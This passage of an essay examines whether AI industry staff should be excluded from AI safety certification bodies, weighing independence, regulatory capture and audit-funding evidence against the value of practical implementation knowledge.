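# Should industry be kept out of AI safety certification bodies? Independence and practical knowledge

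## What certification bodies do and what excluding industry means

A certification body examines a product, system or company and attests that it meets a stated requirement, usually with a mark or label. Buyers rely on the attestation because the certifier did not make what it certifies. Certification is well established in aerospace, food safety and medical devices, where regulation often creates the need for it, but it came later to AI. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation interviewed experts in fields from nuclear safety to cybersecurity for *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), and found that certification was consistently one of the last parts of a governance system to mature. A certifier needs a standard to check against, and in 2023 many AI standards were still in draft.

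Anyone who sets up a certification body for AI safety has to decide what role, if any, people from AI companies may have in it. These people hold much of the implementation knowledge, meaning knowledge of how a safety requirement works, how it fails and what it costs when a company applies it to a real system at full scale. But they also work for the companies that want the certificate. An exclusion rule bars them from some role in the body, such as board member, assessor or funder. It protects the body's independence but may leave it short of people with implementation knowledge.

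### Five jobs behind one label

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to hospitals and wants a label on it as evidence that it is reasonably safe. Providing that label involves several jobs, but people often treat them as one when they argue about industry's role.

Before an AI system can be certified as safe, someone has to define "safe" in measurable terms: which hazards count, which prompts to send, which answers are violations, and how many violations are too many. For example, MLCommons (2026), an AI consortium whose backers include Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and KPMG, announced an assurance programme in February built on AILuminate, its benchmark (a set of test prompts with a scoring rule) for chatbot safety. AILuminate grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent by the share of their answers that violate its standard. According to MLCommons's guide to the results, the grades are relative to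 a composite of the two best-scoring models among those that anyone can download and that have fewer than 15 billion parameters. A chatbot with more than 1.5 times as many violations as the composite gets Fair, and one with more than three times as many gets Poor.

Suppose the composite gives 100 bad answers and a chatbot gives 140, which earns it a Good. If the consortium later rebuilt the composite from better small models that gave only 50 bad answers, the same chatbot would drop to Fair without having changed. Whoever chooses the composite therefore makes a good part of the safety decision before any testing begins.

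Outsiders tend to picture certification as testing, in which someone sends the prompts, grades the answers and records the result. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary for the field, defines testing as the determination of characteristics according to a procedure. Testing a chatbot is less mechanical than this definition suggests, because the tester may have to choose which version to test and how to grade a borderline answer.

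After testing, the certification body decides whether to grant the certificate. ISO/IEC separates this decision from the testing: a reviewer considers whether the evidence is adequate, the body concludes whether the requirements have been met, and the body then issues a statement. Even with a numerical threshold, the decision can require difficult judgments. If the test prompts were in English and some patients write in Portuguese, the body has to decide whether the certificate covers them. If the company updates the model a month later, the body has to decide whether to suspend the certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for outside checks on the companies that build the most capable models, warns that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The certifier therefore has to keep making decisions about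 the same customer.

Accreditation is a formal check, by a higher body, that the certifier is competent and impartial. The accreditor examines the people who examined the chatbot, their methods and their conflicts of interest, rather than the chatbot itself. National accreditors such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service and the Standards Council of Canada already do this for other kinds of certification. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of a working group based at the University of Toronto, gives both as examples. Brundage and colleagues want the field to set up a dedicated accreditation programme for auditors of the most advanced AI.

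The last function is to supervise the whole arrangement by setting its objectives, checking whether it works, and deciding who loses their powers if it does not. Governments usually do at least part of this. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group argued that governments must set the objectives, because the committees that write standards lack the democratic standing to decide what society wants from AI. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States. Its standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

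One organisation can do several of these jobs. MLCommons writes the benchmark and plans to run the official tests and turn the results into a risk label. Its announcement mentions neither an accreditor nor a government supervisor. A standards body, by contrast, writes requirements and need not check whether anyone meets them.

### Certification and its neighbours

Some nearby words need separating.

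- An audit, in ISO/IEC's vocabulary, is the process of gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets set requirements; it may end in a report with no certificate.
- An inspection examines an object and determines whether it conforms, relying on the inspector's professional judgement where the requirements are general.
- Certification is the statement at the end, which a third party issues, that the object has met the requirements.
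- Licensing is a government's permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal.

The last two are easy to confuse in AI policy because some laws require certifiers to be licensed. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records a June discussion draft in the US House of Representatives that would require verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI developers or their systems, to hold an operating licence. A California law of September 2026 has a similar requirement, which it calls registration (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an AI audit needed for compliance with state law must register with the state, which must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

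### The ways in

Industry can enter a certification body by several doors, and they lead to different kinds of influence.

A seat on the governing board gives broad power that takes effect slowly. Board members typically choose the director, approve the budget and set policy, and may never look at a test result. A vote on a technical committee has a narrower but more immediate effect, since the committee settles details such as whether the threshold for Fair is 1.5 times the yardstick or twice. Many standards bodies use a balance rule, which admits industry but caps the share of votes that any one interest may hold. Staff assessors handle one company's evidence at a time. An assessor on loan from a developer has an obvious conflict of interest, which is perhaps why exclusion rules tend to start with assessors.

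Ownership is less visible and gives more influence, because an owner can replace the board. ISO/IEC classes an investor in a product as a first party, like the maker, along with any outside consultant who works under the maker's control. An audit by a firm that the developer controls is therefore self-assessment, even if the firm operates under its own name.

Fees are the most common tie between certifiers and the industry. AI Frontiers' essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, under most American proposals for private verifiers, the developer would typically choose its certifier as well as pay it. Selection is arguably the bigger problem, because a certifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to please the developer that a flat fee from a common fund would not create.

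Finally, a company can advise without voting. It can comment on drafts and explain why a test gives misleading results on its system, but take no part in the decision. ISO/IEC distinguishes a "member" of a scheme, which helps to develop, revise or approve its rules, from a "participant", which only operates under them, and a developer can remain a participant without becoming a member.

Excluding industry means something different for each job:

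| Job | What it settles for the chatbot | What shutting industry out would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the requirement | Which answers are violations, and how many are too many | No developer votes on the benchmark, though developers might still comment on drafts |
| Testing | How the chatbot scores | Nobody on a developer's payroll runs or grades the test, though the developer still has to supply the system |
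| Deciding | Whether the label is granted, what it covers, when it lapses | No employee, owner or competitor of the developer takes part in the ruling |
| Accrediting | Whether the certifier is fit to certify | Neither developers nor, on a stricter view, other certifiers judge the certifier |
| Supervising | What the scheme is for, and who loses their powers | No serving industry people among the supervisors, though public hearings stay open to them |

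In the accreditation row, "industry" means certifiers, because they are the ones an accreditor's decisions affect. If an accreditor barred AI developers from its panels but filled them with people from certification firms, the industry with an interest in the decisions would still be on the panels.

Rules can also keep industry out of assessment while letting it help write standards. The EU's AI Act does this for its "notified bodies", the certifiers that may assess high-risk AI systems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of any other operator with an economic interest in that system, and of the provider's competitors. The body's managers and assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI, or do consultancy that might conflict with their independence. The same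 article requires notified bodies to take part in European standards organisations, or at least to keep up with the relevant standards. Companies put a good deal of effort into standards work, so certifiers may work alongside developers when requirements are drafted. California makes a similar split in a companion law, which requires engineers from competing AI companies in its advisory working groups but forbids verification organisations to depend on the companies they assess (CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026).

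### Who counts as industry

A workable starting definition of an industry participant is a person who is paid by, or holds a stake in, a company that the body's decisions affect. This definition works well for current employees but badly for other people, partly because a rule can only address ties, while everyone's aim is fair judgement. ISO/IEC defines impartiality as objectivity about the outcome and independence as freedom from another's control or authority. In the debate over AI certifiers, independence has to cover money, ownership and career prospects as well as control. People can still be fair or prejudiced whatever their ties, but rules target ties because they leave records.

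An engineer who left a developer but kept her shares still has a stake in it. If she sold them, she falls outside the definition, although she may be asked to judge work she did herself. AB 1405 addresses this with a cooling-off period, a set time that must pass between working for a company and judging it. An audit firm may not assign someone to a company that employed her in the preceding twelve months if her position there involved material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit. So the engineer who built a chatbot's filter must wait a year, while a colleague from the sales team may not have to. An assessor who hopes for a job at the company also has a tie to it, even if she has never been on its payroll. The California law forbids job talks during the audit, but the legislature dropped a provision that would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the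 company for twelve months afterwards. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, OpenAI alumni founded AVERI, the audit institute where Brundage works, so a lifetime ban on former developers would have kept them all out.

An academic with a company grant is employed only by her university, but the definition covers her when that company is under review because the company funds her work. It is less clear whether it should also cover her when the company's rival is under review, or when the grant went to the laboratory next door. The test in AB 1405 is whether an interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence or objectivity, rather than whether it appears on a list of forbidden ties. That is sensible, but it means someone has to judge which auditors are independent enough.

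The hospital that buys the chatbot uses AI but does not build it. ISO/IEC classes such a buyer as a second party, meaning someone with a user interest, along with consumer groups and product regulators. Under this definition none of them is a third party, so none of them can certify. The hospital wants a safe chatbot, but if it has already signed the contract, it also wants the chatbot to pass. Article 31 distinguishes between uses by their purpose. A notified body's managers and assessors may not be directly involved in the use of high-risk systems, but the body may use assessed systems that its own operations need, and staff may use them privately. Barring all users would soon leave nobody to assess the systems.

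Read literally, the definition makes every certifier that depends on developers' fees an industry participant, so an exclusion rule would abolish the ordinary way of paying for certification. AB 1405 therefore provides that reasonable payment for the audit is not, by itself, a forbidden interest. Brundage and colleagues would set the payment rule by how much confidence the audit has to support, and they describe four levels of assurance. For the lowest, which they guess would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, standard disclosure of conflicts is enough. From the level they call "high assurance" upwards, where the cost could reach several million dollars a year, someone other than the audited company must pay. Although a fee for one assessment and a contract worth millions every year are both "payment by industry", there is little reason to expect them to influence a small audit firm equally.

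A rival developer has no tie to the company. It did not make the chatbot and does not own or use it, so on a literal reading of ISO/IEC's definition it could count as a third party. But it would want the chatbot to fail, and it would get a close look at a competitor's product. This is presumably why Article 31 expressly names competitors. The danger is different when rivals together write a requirement that will bind them all. Each has a reason to expose the others' self-serving arguments, but all of them have a reason to prefer a threshold they already meet.

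Someone who works for a rival of the company seeking certification is a poor judge of whether to grant the certificate, but the same person may give useful advice on the benchmark. A blanket answer to whether industry should be kept out will therefore be wrong in some cases. Excluding industry keeps commercial ties from influencing judgements, but it also loses knowledge of implementation. The question is for which jobs and roles exclusion gains more than it loses.

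## The argument that exclusion protects independence

The case for keeping industry people out of a certification body runs in four steps:

1. Certifying that an AI system is safe leaves the certifier wide discretion.
2. People with a stake in the result bend that discretion, knowingly or not.
3. Disclosing the stake, or stepping aside from particular decisions, does not cure this.
4. Removing those people removes the stake.

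Anyone who accepts all four claims should want to exclude industry from every role that involves discretion, unless losing its knowledge would do more harm than the bias. Good evidence supports the claim about stakes. The last claim is the weakest, and it matters most in practice, because a body with no industry members can still depend on industry funding.

### How much a certifier decides for itself

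It matters who certifies a chatbot because the work requires judgment. According to Brundage and colleagues, the field has no generally accepted audit criteria for the most capable AI systems that are detailed enough to use. They want auditors to choose their own metrics, decide how to elicit the behaviour they are testing, set the standard for success and widen the inquiry when something unexpected turns up. Otherwise auditors would only be checking whatever approach the company had already picked.

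In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, said it is very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who works on evaluation, said that more things can make results vary as testing moves from a model to a system to several interacting agents. Two competent evaluators can therefore test the same chatbot and honestly disagree, which makes a lenient evaluator hard to catch.

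One reply is to limit auditors' discretion. Auditors could register their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, and document their work so that others could repeat it. Brundage and colleagues recommend both, but they also warn that developers will optimise for any fixed metric, and that standards bodies take years to revise standards that AI makes obsolete in months. Much of the discretion would also move to whoever writes the protocol rather than disappear, as it does with the composite behind AILuminate's grades.

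### What a stake does to a measurement

Even precise measurement gives limited protection. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator.

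The written safeguards were strict. An audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator recertified teams every two years and could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. Yet auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), and plants that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 on average. For most plants, taking the required samples and having a laboratory analyse them cost more than that, so some auditors were presumably not taking the samples.

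The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the two largest cities in the state. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
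- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings lay closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect the checks. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded it, while the colleges found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings were just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

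The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading when it was paid from the pool. The result is therefore hard to attribute to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

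Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit visits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants under the new system than at the others, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The cuts came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The better audits worked partly because a government regulator acted on them. It reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants made the cuts.

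A chimney reading leaves much less room for judgement than a verdict on a chatbot's safety, yet auditors with a commercial stake misreported more than a quarter of their readings. A similar stake could distort AI certification at least as much, though more likely through biased judgements than invented numbers.

Inventing readings is deliberate dishonesty, so the Gujarat case provides little evidence about biases people do not notice. On those biases, Duflo and colleagues cite Max Bazerman and his co-authors, who argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business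 at stake. A credit rating is more like an AI safety certificate than a dust reading is, because it is a judgement about an uncertain future.

The main objection is that certifiers depend on their reputations, so a lenient one should lose customers. Duflo and colleagues found some sign of this even in Gujarat, where auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But the penalty may come too late to deter leniency. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points to the agencies that gave top ratings to bundles of risky loans before the 2008 crash. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, and the consequences for the agencies came years later and never threatened their survival.

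A different objection is that ties to industry do not always make people lenient. AVERI, Brundage's audit institute, told Fortune (2026) that its donors include current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Brundage said these people know where the problems are and would love to see more accountability. That is plausible for some of them. A rule that assumes every former employee will defend the company will exclude some of its best-informed critics.

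### From a biased auditor to a captured body

A stake can also bias an entire institution. Capture occurs when a body set up to check an industry comes to serve that industry's interests. The idea is usually traced to the economist George Stigler, who wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but later writers attached it to him.

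Stigler started from the fact that the state can compel people. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, fix prices, restrict substitutes or keep out new rivals. A few producers each gain a lot from such measures, while millions of consumers each lose a little and seldom notice, so the producers find it easier to organise. They can lobby, pay for campaigns and, according to ProMarket's (2021) summary of the theory, reward officials with jobs afterwards.

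Stigler's most relevant example is a technical rule. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, apparently to protect roads. But Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, and only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways made longer hauls and had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were better. So the public interest had some influence, but it competed with other interests.

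A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article, and its main example is the line about industry acquiring regulation. Stigler was also writing about governments, and a private certifier can't compel anyone unless a law gives it that power. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Once a certificate is compulsory, whoever sets its terms has something like the power Stigler described.

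Later scholars of regulation described kinds of capture that need no reward. In one, a regulator that learns most of what it knows from the companies it oversees tends to see problems as those companies do. AI evaluators are highly vulnerable to this. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure as implicit, because nobody has to ask an evaluator to soften a finding if both sides know the evaluator will want access to the next model.

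Shared culture can also weaken independence, because people who trained together, work in the same buildings and meet at the same parties come to agree on which risks are serious and what counts as reasonable behaviour by a company. Richard Posner wrote in 1969 that regulators and their staffs are necessarily "intimately involved" in one industry's affairs, which exposes them to pressure (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2010). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is a modern example of this closeness. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff.

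Besides lenient certificates, capture gives another reason for exclusion, which is that large companies can use safety rules against small ones. Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Conversable Economist (2022) summarises a milder view from Sam Peltzman, an economist in the same tradition. He thinks requirements to prove that new drugs are safe and effective may do good on balance, but established firms can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators. Peltzman makes a similar point about the American banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market.

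Brundage and colleagues expect that some small AI start-ups could not manage even a low-level audit and might drop products because of it. If the largest developers sat on the board that writes the requirements, they would have a reason to like expensive ones. Excluding them removes that motive, but a costly requirement favours big companies even if disinterested professors wrote it, and professors may not know that it is costly. Political influence doesn't always hurt small firms, either. In Stigler's own figures on oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest 3.8%.

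### Why disclosure may not be enough

Because excluding industry is a drastic measure, a certification body might instead let industry members serve if they declare their interests and leave the room when their own company is discussed.

The most developed disclosure rules for AI evaluators are in AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups founded in December 2025. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts and bars payment that depends on the findings. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The paper also argues that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar competitor control. It adds that the standard is lenient about family ties and friendships and lets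 donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented brother and sister who found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation group, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to match what he gave up.

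Better drafting could close most of these gaps, but an evaluator's interest in future access is harder to deal with. Every evaluator hopes the developer will invite it back, so declaring this would tell the reader nothing. Recusal only works when conflicts are unusual, and if every evaluator with this interest stepped aside, nobody would be left to do the work. Gyges thinks that under the rules accountants follow, METR would probably have to recuse itself from judging Anthropic altogether.

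Brundage and colleagues accept that the field is small, with probably only a few hundred people working full-time on safety evaluation. Many AI experts also hold shares in frontier companies, and former employees cannot easily sell theirs at short notice because many of those companies are private. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose rules that vary by role. A lead auditor may hold no direct equity in the company under audit, other team members must disclose theirs, and a recent employee can work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task. This sensible compromise weakens the case for a blanket ban more than any general defence of disclosure does.

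Disclosure also has some value by itself. Gyges could criticise METR's social ties because METR was open about them. But readers still have to correct for such ties themselves, and a hospital manager who learns that an assessor once worked for the developer won't know how much to discount the certificate. How much these undisclosed ties change results is unknown. Bak-Coleman's evidence is the wording of a rule, not a comparison of evaluations with and without it.

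American financial auditing relied heavily on this gentler kind of remedy. After the Enron scandal, the securities regulator's rules on auditor independence focused on restricting and disclosing auditors' other work for their clients. Three of the regulator's former chairmen testified in favour of mandatory rotation, which did not become law. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

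### Exclusion and public trust

Another argument for exclusion is that a certificate is useful only if the public believes it. Even if industry members of a board judged every case perfectly, sceptics could not tell that they had, whereas an exclusion rule is easy to explain.

Suspicion about an organisation's funding can spread quickly. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that money behind METR traces back to a large Anthropic shareholder. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that the claim had drawn nearly five million views, but did not check it. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the funders Bass named, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. METR declines payment from AI labs, though they give it substantial free use of their models for testing.

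METR had therefore already excluded the most obvious tie, and it was still criticized. This could be a reason for stricter rules that also cover a donor's investments, or a reason to doubt that any rule about ties can satisfy a determined critic. The opposite danger is that the public will trust a body more than it deserves because its board looks independent. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind the state's two recent auditor bills, fears testing that companies use mainly to reassure people.

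### What remains when the industry people have gone

The auditors in Gujarat worked for firms separate from the plants, the regulator had certified them, and the law limited how long they could serve one customer. A rule against plant employees on audit teams would have changed nothing, because the auditors' financial interest came from being hired and paid by the plants.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. Self-review gets the lowest grade, followed by review by a second team under the same managers. A separate organisation paid by the audited company ranks next, and the paper places most third-party audits of algorithms in this grade. The top grade goes to an auditor that has enforceable rights of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company. The scale does not consider where an auditor previously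 worked.

Fees are the most visible remaining tie. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic announced in September that it would pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators inside the company, but added that pooled or government funding would be better.

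Even with industry excluded, certifiers can still hope for a future job there, and this is hard to police in a small field. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds people moving between AI companies, philanthropies and the evaluation groups in the AI Evaluator Forum, including a chief executive who used to advise OpenAI on policy. Cooling-off periods help, but they only delay the reward.

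Dependence on the developer for information may be the hardest kind to remove, because changing who pays the evaluator doesn't end it. Even if a philanthropist funds an evaluator completely, the developer still decides whether to grant access. A legal right of access would fix part of this. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that when assessments are compulsory, companies tend to do the minimum and assessors find it harder to win the cooperation they need for deeper changes.

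Excluding industry people from a certification body removes the stakes they bring with them, such as a salary or shares, but the body still acquires interests of its own from its customers.

### Who should choose and pay the assessor

Dependence on customers is why the essay in AI Frontiers, which the Institute for Law & AI has republished, objects to letting developers choose and pay their certifiers. Its target is a family of proposals under which the state sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations, which compete for developers' business. (The essay's remark that California's SB 813 had failed is out of date, since the bill is now law.)

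Fathom, a nonprofit that drafted model legislation for independent verification, defends the approach in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. It stresses that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are separate entities, with government setting the outcomes. Government can also revoke the licence of an organisation that fails to deliver those outcomes. This is better than self-assessment, but the credit rating agencies were also separate from the banks, and Scholl notes that the government had certified them.

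The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. A certifier can keep a customer by rating it too favorably, but an insurer that does so charges too little and then has to pay for any accident out of its own capital, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. Brundage and colleagues also think insurers would be natural employers of auditors, though they don't recommend a payment model yet because there is so little evidence on the alternatives.

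Insurers, however, have been backing away from AI. Riedenstein's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (2025) cites a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that insurers can't set prices without data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are, which they lack. It proposes a national incident database and a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that hit many policyholders at once.

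A backstop would make insurance easier to buy, but it would weaken the insurer's reason to be strict, because taxpayers would carry some of the loss. The insurer's incentive is also weakest for the worst accidents, which the public cares about most, because an insurer that a disaster would bankrupt loses no more if the disaster is ten times larger.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, that was roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company, comparable to the audit fees of large listed companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and would rotate assessors after a set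 period so that none became attached to one developer.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding. Contributors to a voluntary fund can stop paying, so the people running it would have to worry about offending them, much as a single auditor worries about offending the companies that pay it. A compulsory levy would be less vulnerable to this pressure.

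The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for paying auditors from a pool, but it tested the pool as part of a package and could not separate the effects of each part. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Even when auditors are paid from a pool, companies can still shop for a lenient one unless someone else makes the choice. If nobody checks their work, auditors may simply take the higher pay and do no better. An AI fund that let developers veto assessors, or never checked the assessors' work, would copy only part of the package that worked.

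Scholl objects that assigning verifiers at random destroys the competition that is supposed to make them improve their tests. This is a fair criticism of a plain lottery. But in Gujarat auditors had been competing on price and leniency, and the second-year bonus made them compete on accuracy. Reported pollution at the plants in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. That comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that random assignment and competition can coexist. Where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year, which would suit AI developers.

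Paying auditors for accuracy requires someone who can check their results. In Gujarat, the checkers could return to the same chimney with the same instruments. They were experienced samplers from a higher class of auditor that the rules barred from auditing those plants. An AI scheme would need checkers as skilled as the evaluators, with the same access to the model and no prospect of winning the evaluation contract. In a field of a few hundred specialists, most people with that skill work for a developer, used to work for one, or compete for the same evaluations.

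## The argument that certifiers need people who have implemented the rules

A certification body that excludes everyone from AI companies may be independent but unable to do its job. Critics of such exclusion point out that a safety requirement can look sound on paper and still prove unworkable or useless when a company applies it to millions of users. The companies have the practical knowledge needed to spot such problems in advance, but much of it is unwritten or secret, and it goes out of date quickly. The critics argue that a certifier can't get this knowledge by inviting comments and reading documents, so the people who have it must take part in the body's work.

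The argument also depends on an assumption its supporters seldom state, that people who have implemented the rules will share what they know truthfully once they are involved in certification. That assumption and the claim about consultation are both doubtful, but the rest of the argument is largely right.

### A filter that fails at scale

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a certification body requires chatbot companies to run a filter that flags harmful conversations and to have a person read every flagged conversation within a day. The body tests one company's filter on 1,000 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones. The filter catches 950 of the harmful ones (95%) and wrongly flags five of the harmless ones (0.5%). More than 99% of the conversations it flags in the test are harmful, and the company gets its certificate.

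But the company's chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, and only 1 in 100,000 is harmful. The filter catches about 950 of those 1,000 harmful conversations, the rate measured in the test. It also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, which adds about 500,000 false alarms, so only about 0.2% of the alarms are real. If a person needs five minutes to read each one, the company needs about 42,000 hours of reading a day, or more than 5,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Each of them would see a real case roughly once every five or six working days, and someone who finds nothing for a week will probably stop reading carefully. The company would also be tempted to make the filter less sensitive, which would reduce the workload but miss more harmful conversations.

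The company could solve this problem by adding a slower second filter to check the alarms from the first. If it kept 95% of the real alarms and only 2% of the false ones, people would have about 10,900 conversations to read each day, which fewer than 120 of them could do. A better rule would therefore limit missed harm and let the company decide how to sort the alarms, rather than require a person to read everything.

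Any statistician could work out that when few conversations are harmful, most of a filter's alarms can be false, as happens when healthy people are screened for a rare disease. An outsider would lack the inputs, chiefly the share of conversations that are harmful and the filter's false alarm rate on live traffic, which may be much worse than on the test set. A certifier can demand those numbers, but it is harder to demand information that no outsider thought to ask for. Perhaps the false alarms come mostly from nurses asking about overdoses, or perhaps people whose conversations are blocked rephrase the request until it gets through. Someone who had run the team that reviews flagged conversations would mention these things unprompted. That is a good reason for certifiers to consult such a person, but it doesn't by itself justify giving her a vote.

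### Where the knowledge sits

Industries with complicated technology often have few people who understand it, and governments struggle to hire them. *Changing Business as Usual*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), gives this as a main reason why such industries partly police themselves. The pay gap is far wider in AI. According to AMC Insights (2026), inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Few private employers compete for people in the fields arms inspectors come from, but AI companies would readily hire a good AI inspector.

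But knowledge inside a company doesn't always reach the people who speak for it. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, a survey commissioned by its operator, Transocean, found that about 46% of those asked on the rig felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. An AI company's representative on a certification board would probably be a policy executive, who may be nearly as removed from the review work as a professor is.

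Sometimes a whole company misses a safety problem. The nuclear engineer Dave Lochbaum (2017) wrote that the owners of several American nuclear plants, including Davis-Besse and Millstone, did not recognise their own poor safety cultures, although they had the same evidence as the government regulator. He found a similar failure inside the regulator, where more than three-quarters of senior and middle managers thought well of how it handled dissent, but fewer than half of the overall workforce did.

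AI developers do not hold all the relevant knowledge either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) traces the science of testing AI for dangerous capabilities, and the science of controlling potentially untrustworthy AI systems, to two 2024 papers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. Outsiders can evidently lead on how to test a model, but developers know more about how safeguards work in live products, which is the knowledge a certifier would miss most. Because both fields are so young, the methods an engineer learned at a developer may be out of date two years after she leaves, so cooling-off periods sacrifice more practical knowledge in AI than in accounting.

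### Whether consultation can replace a seat

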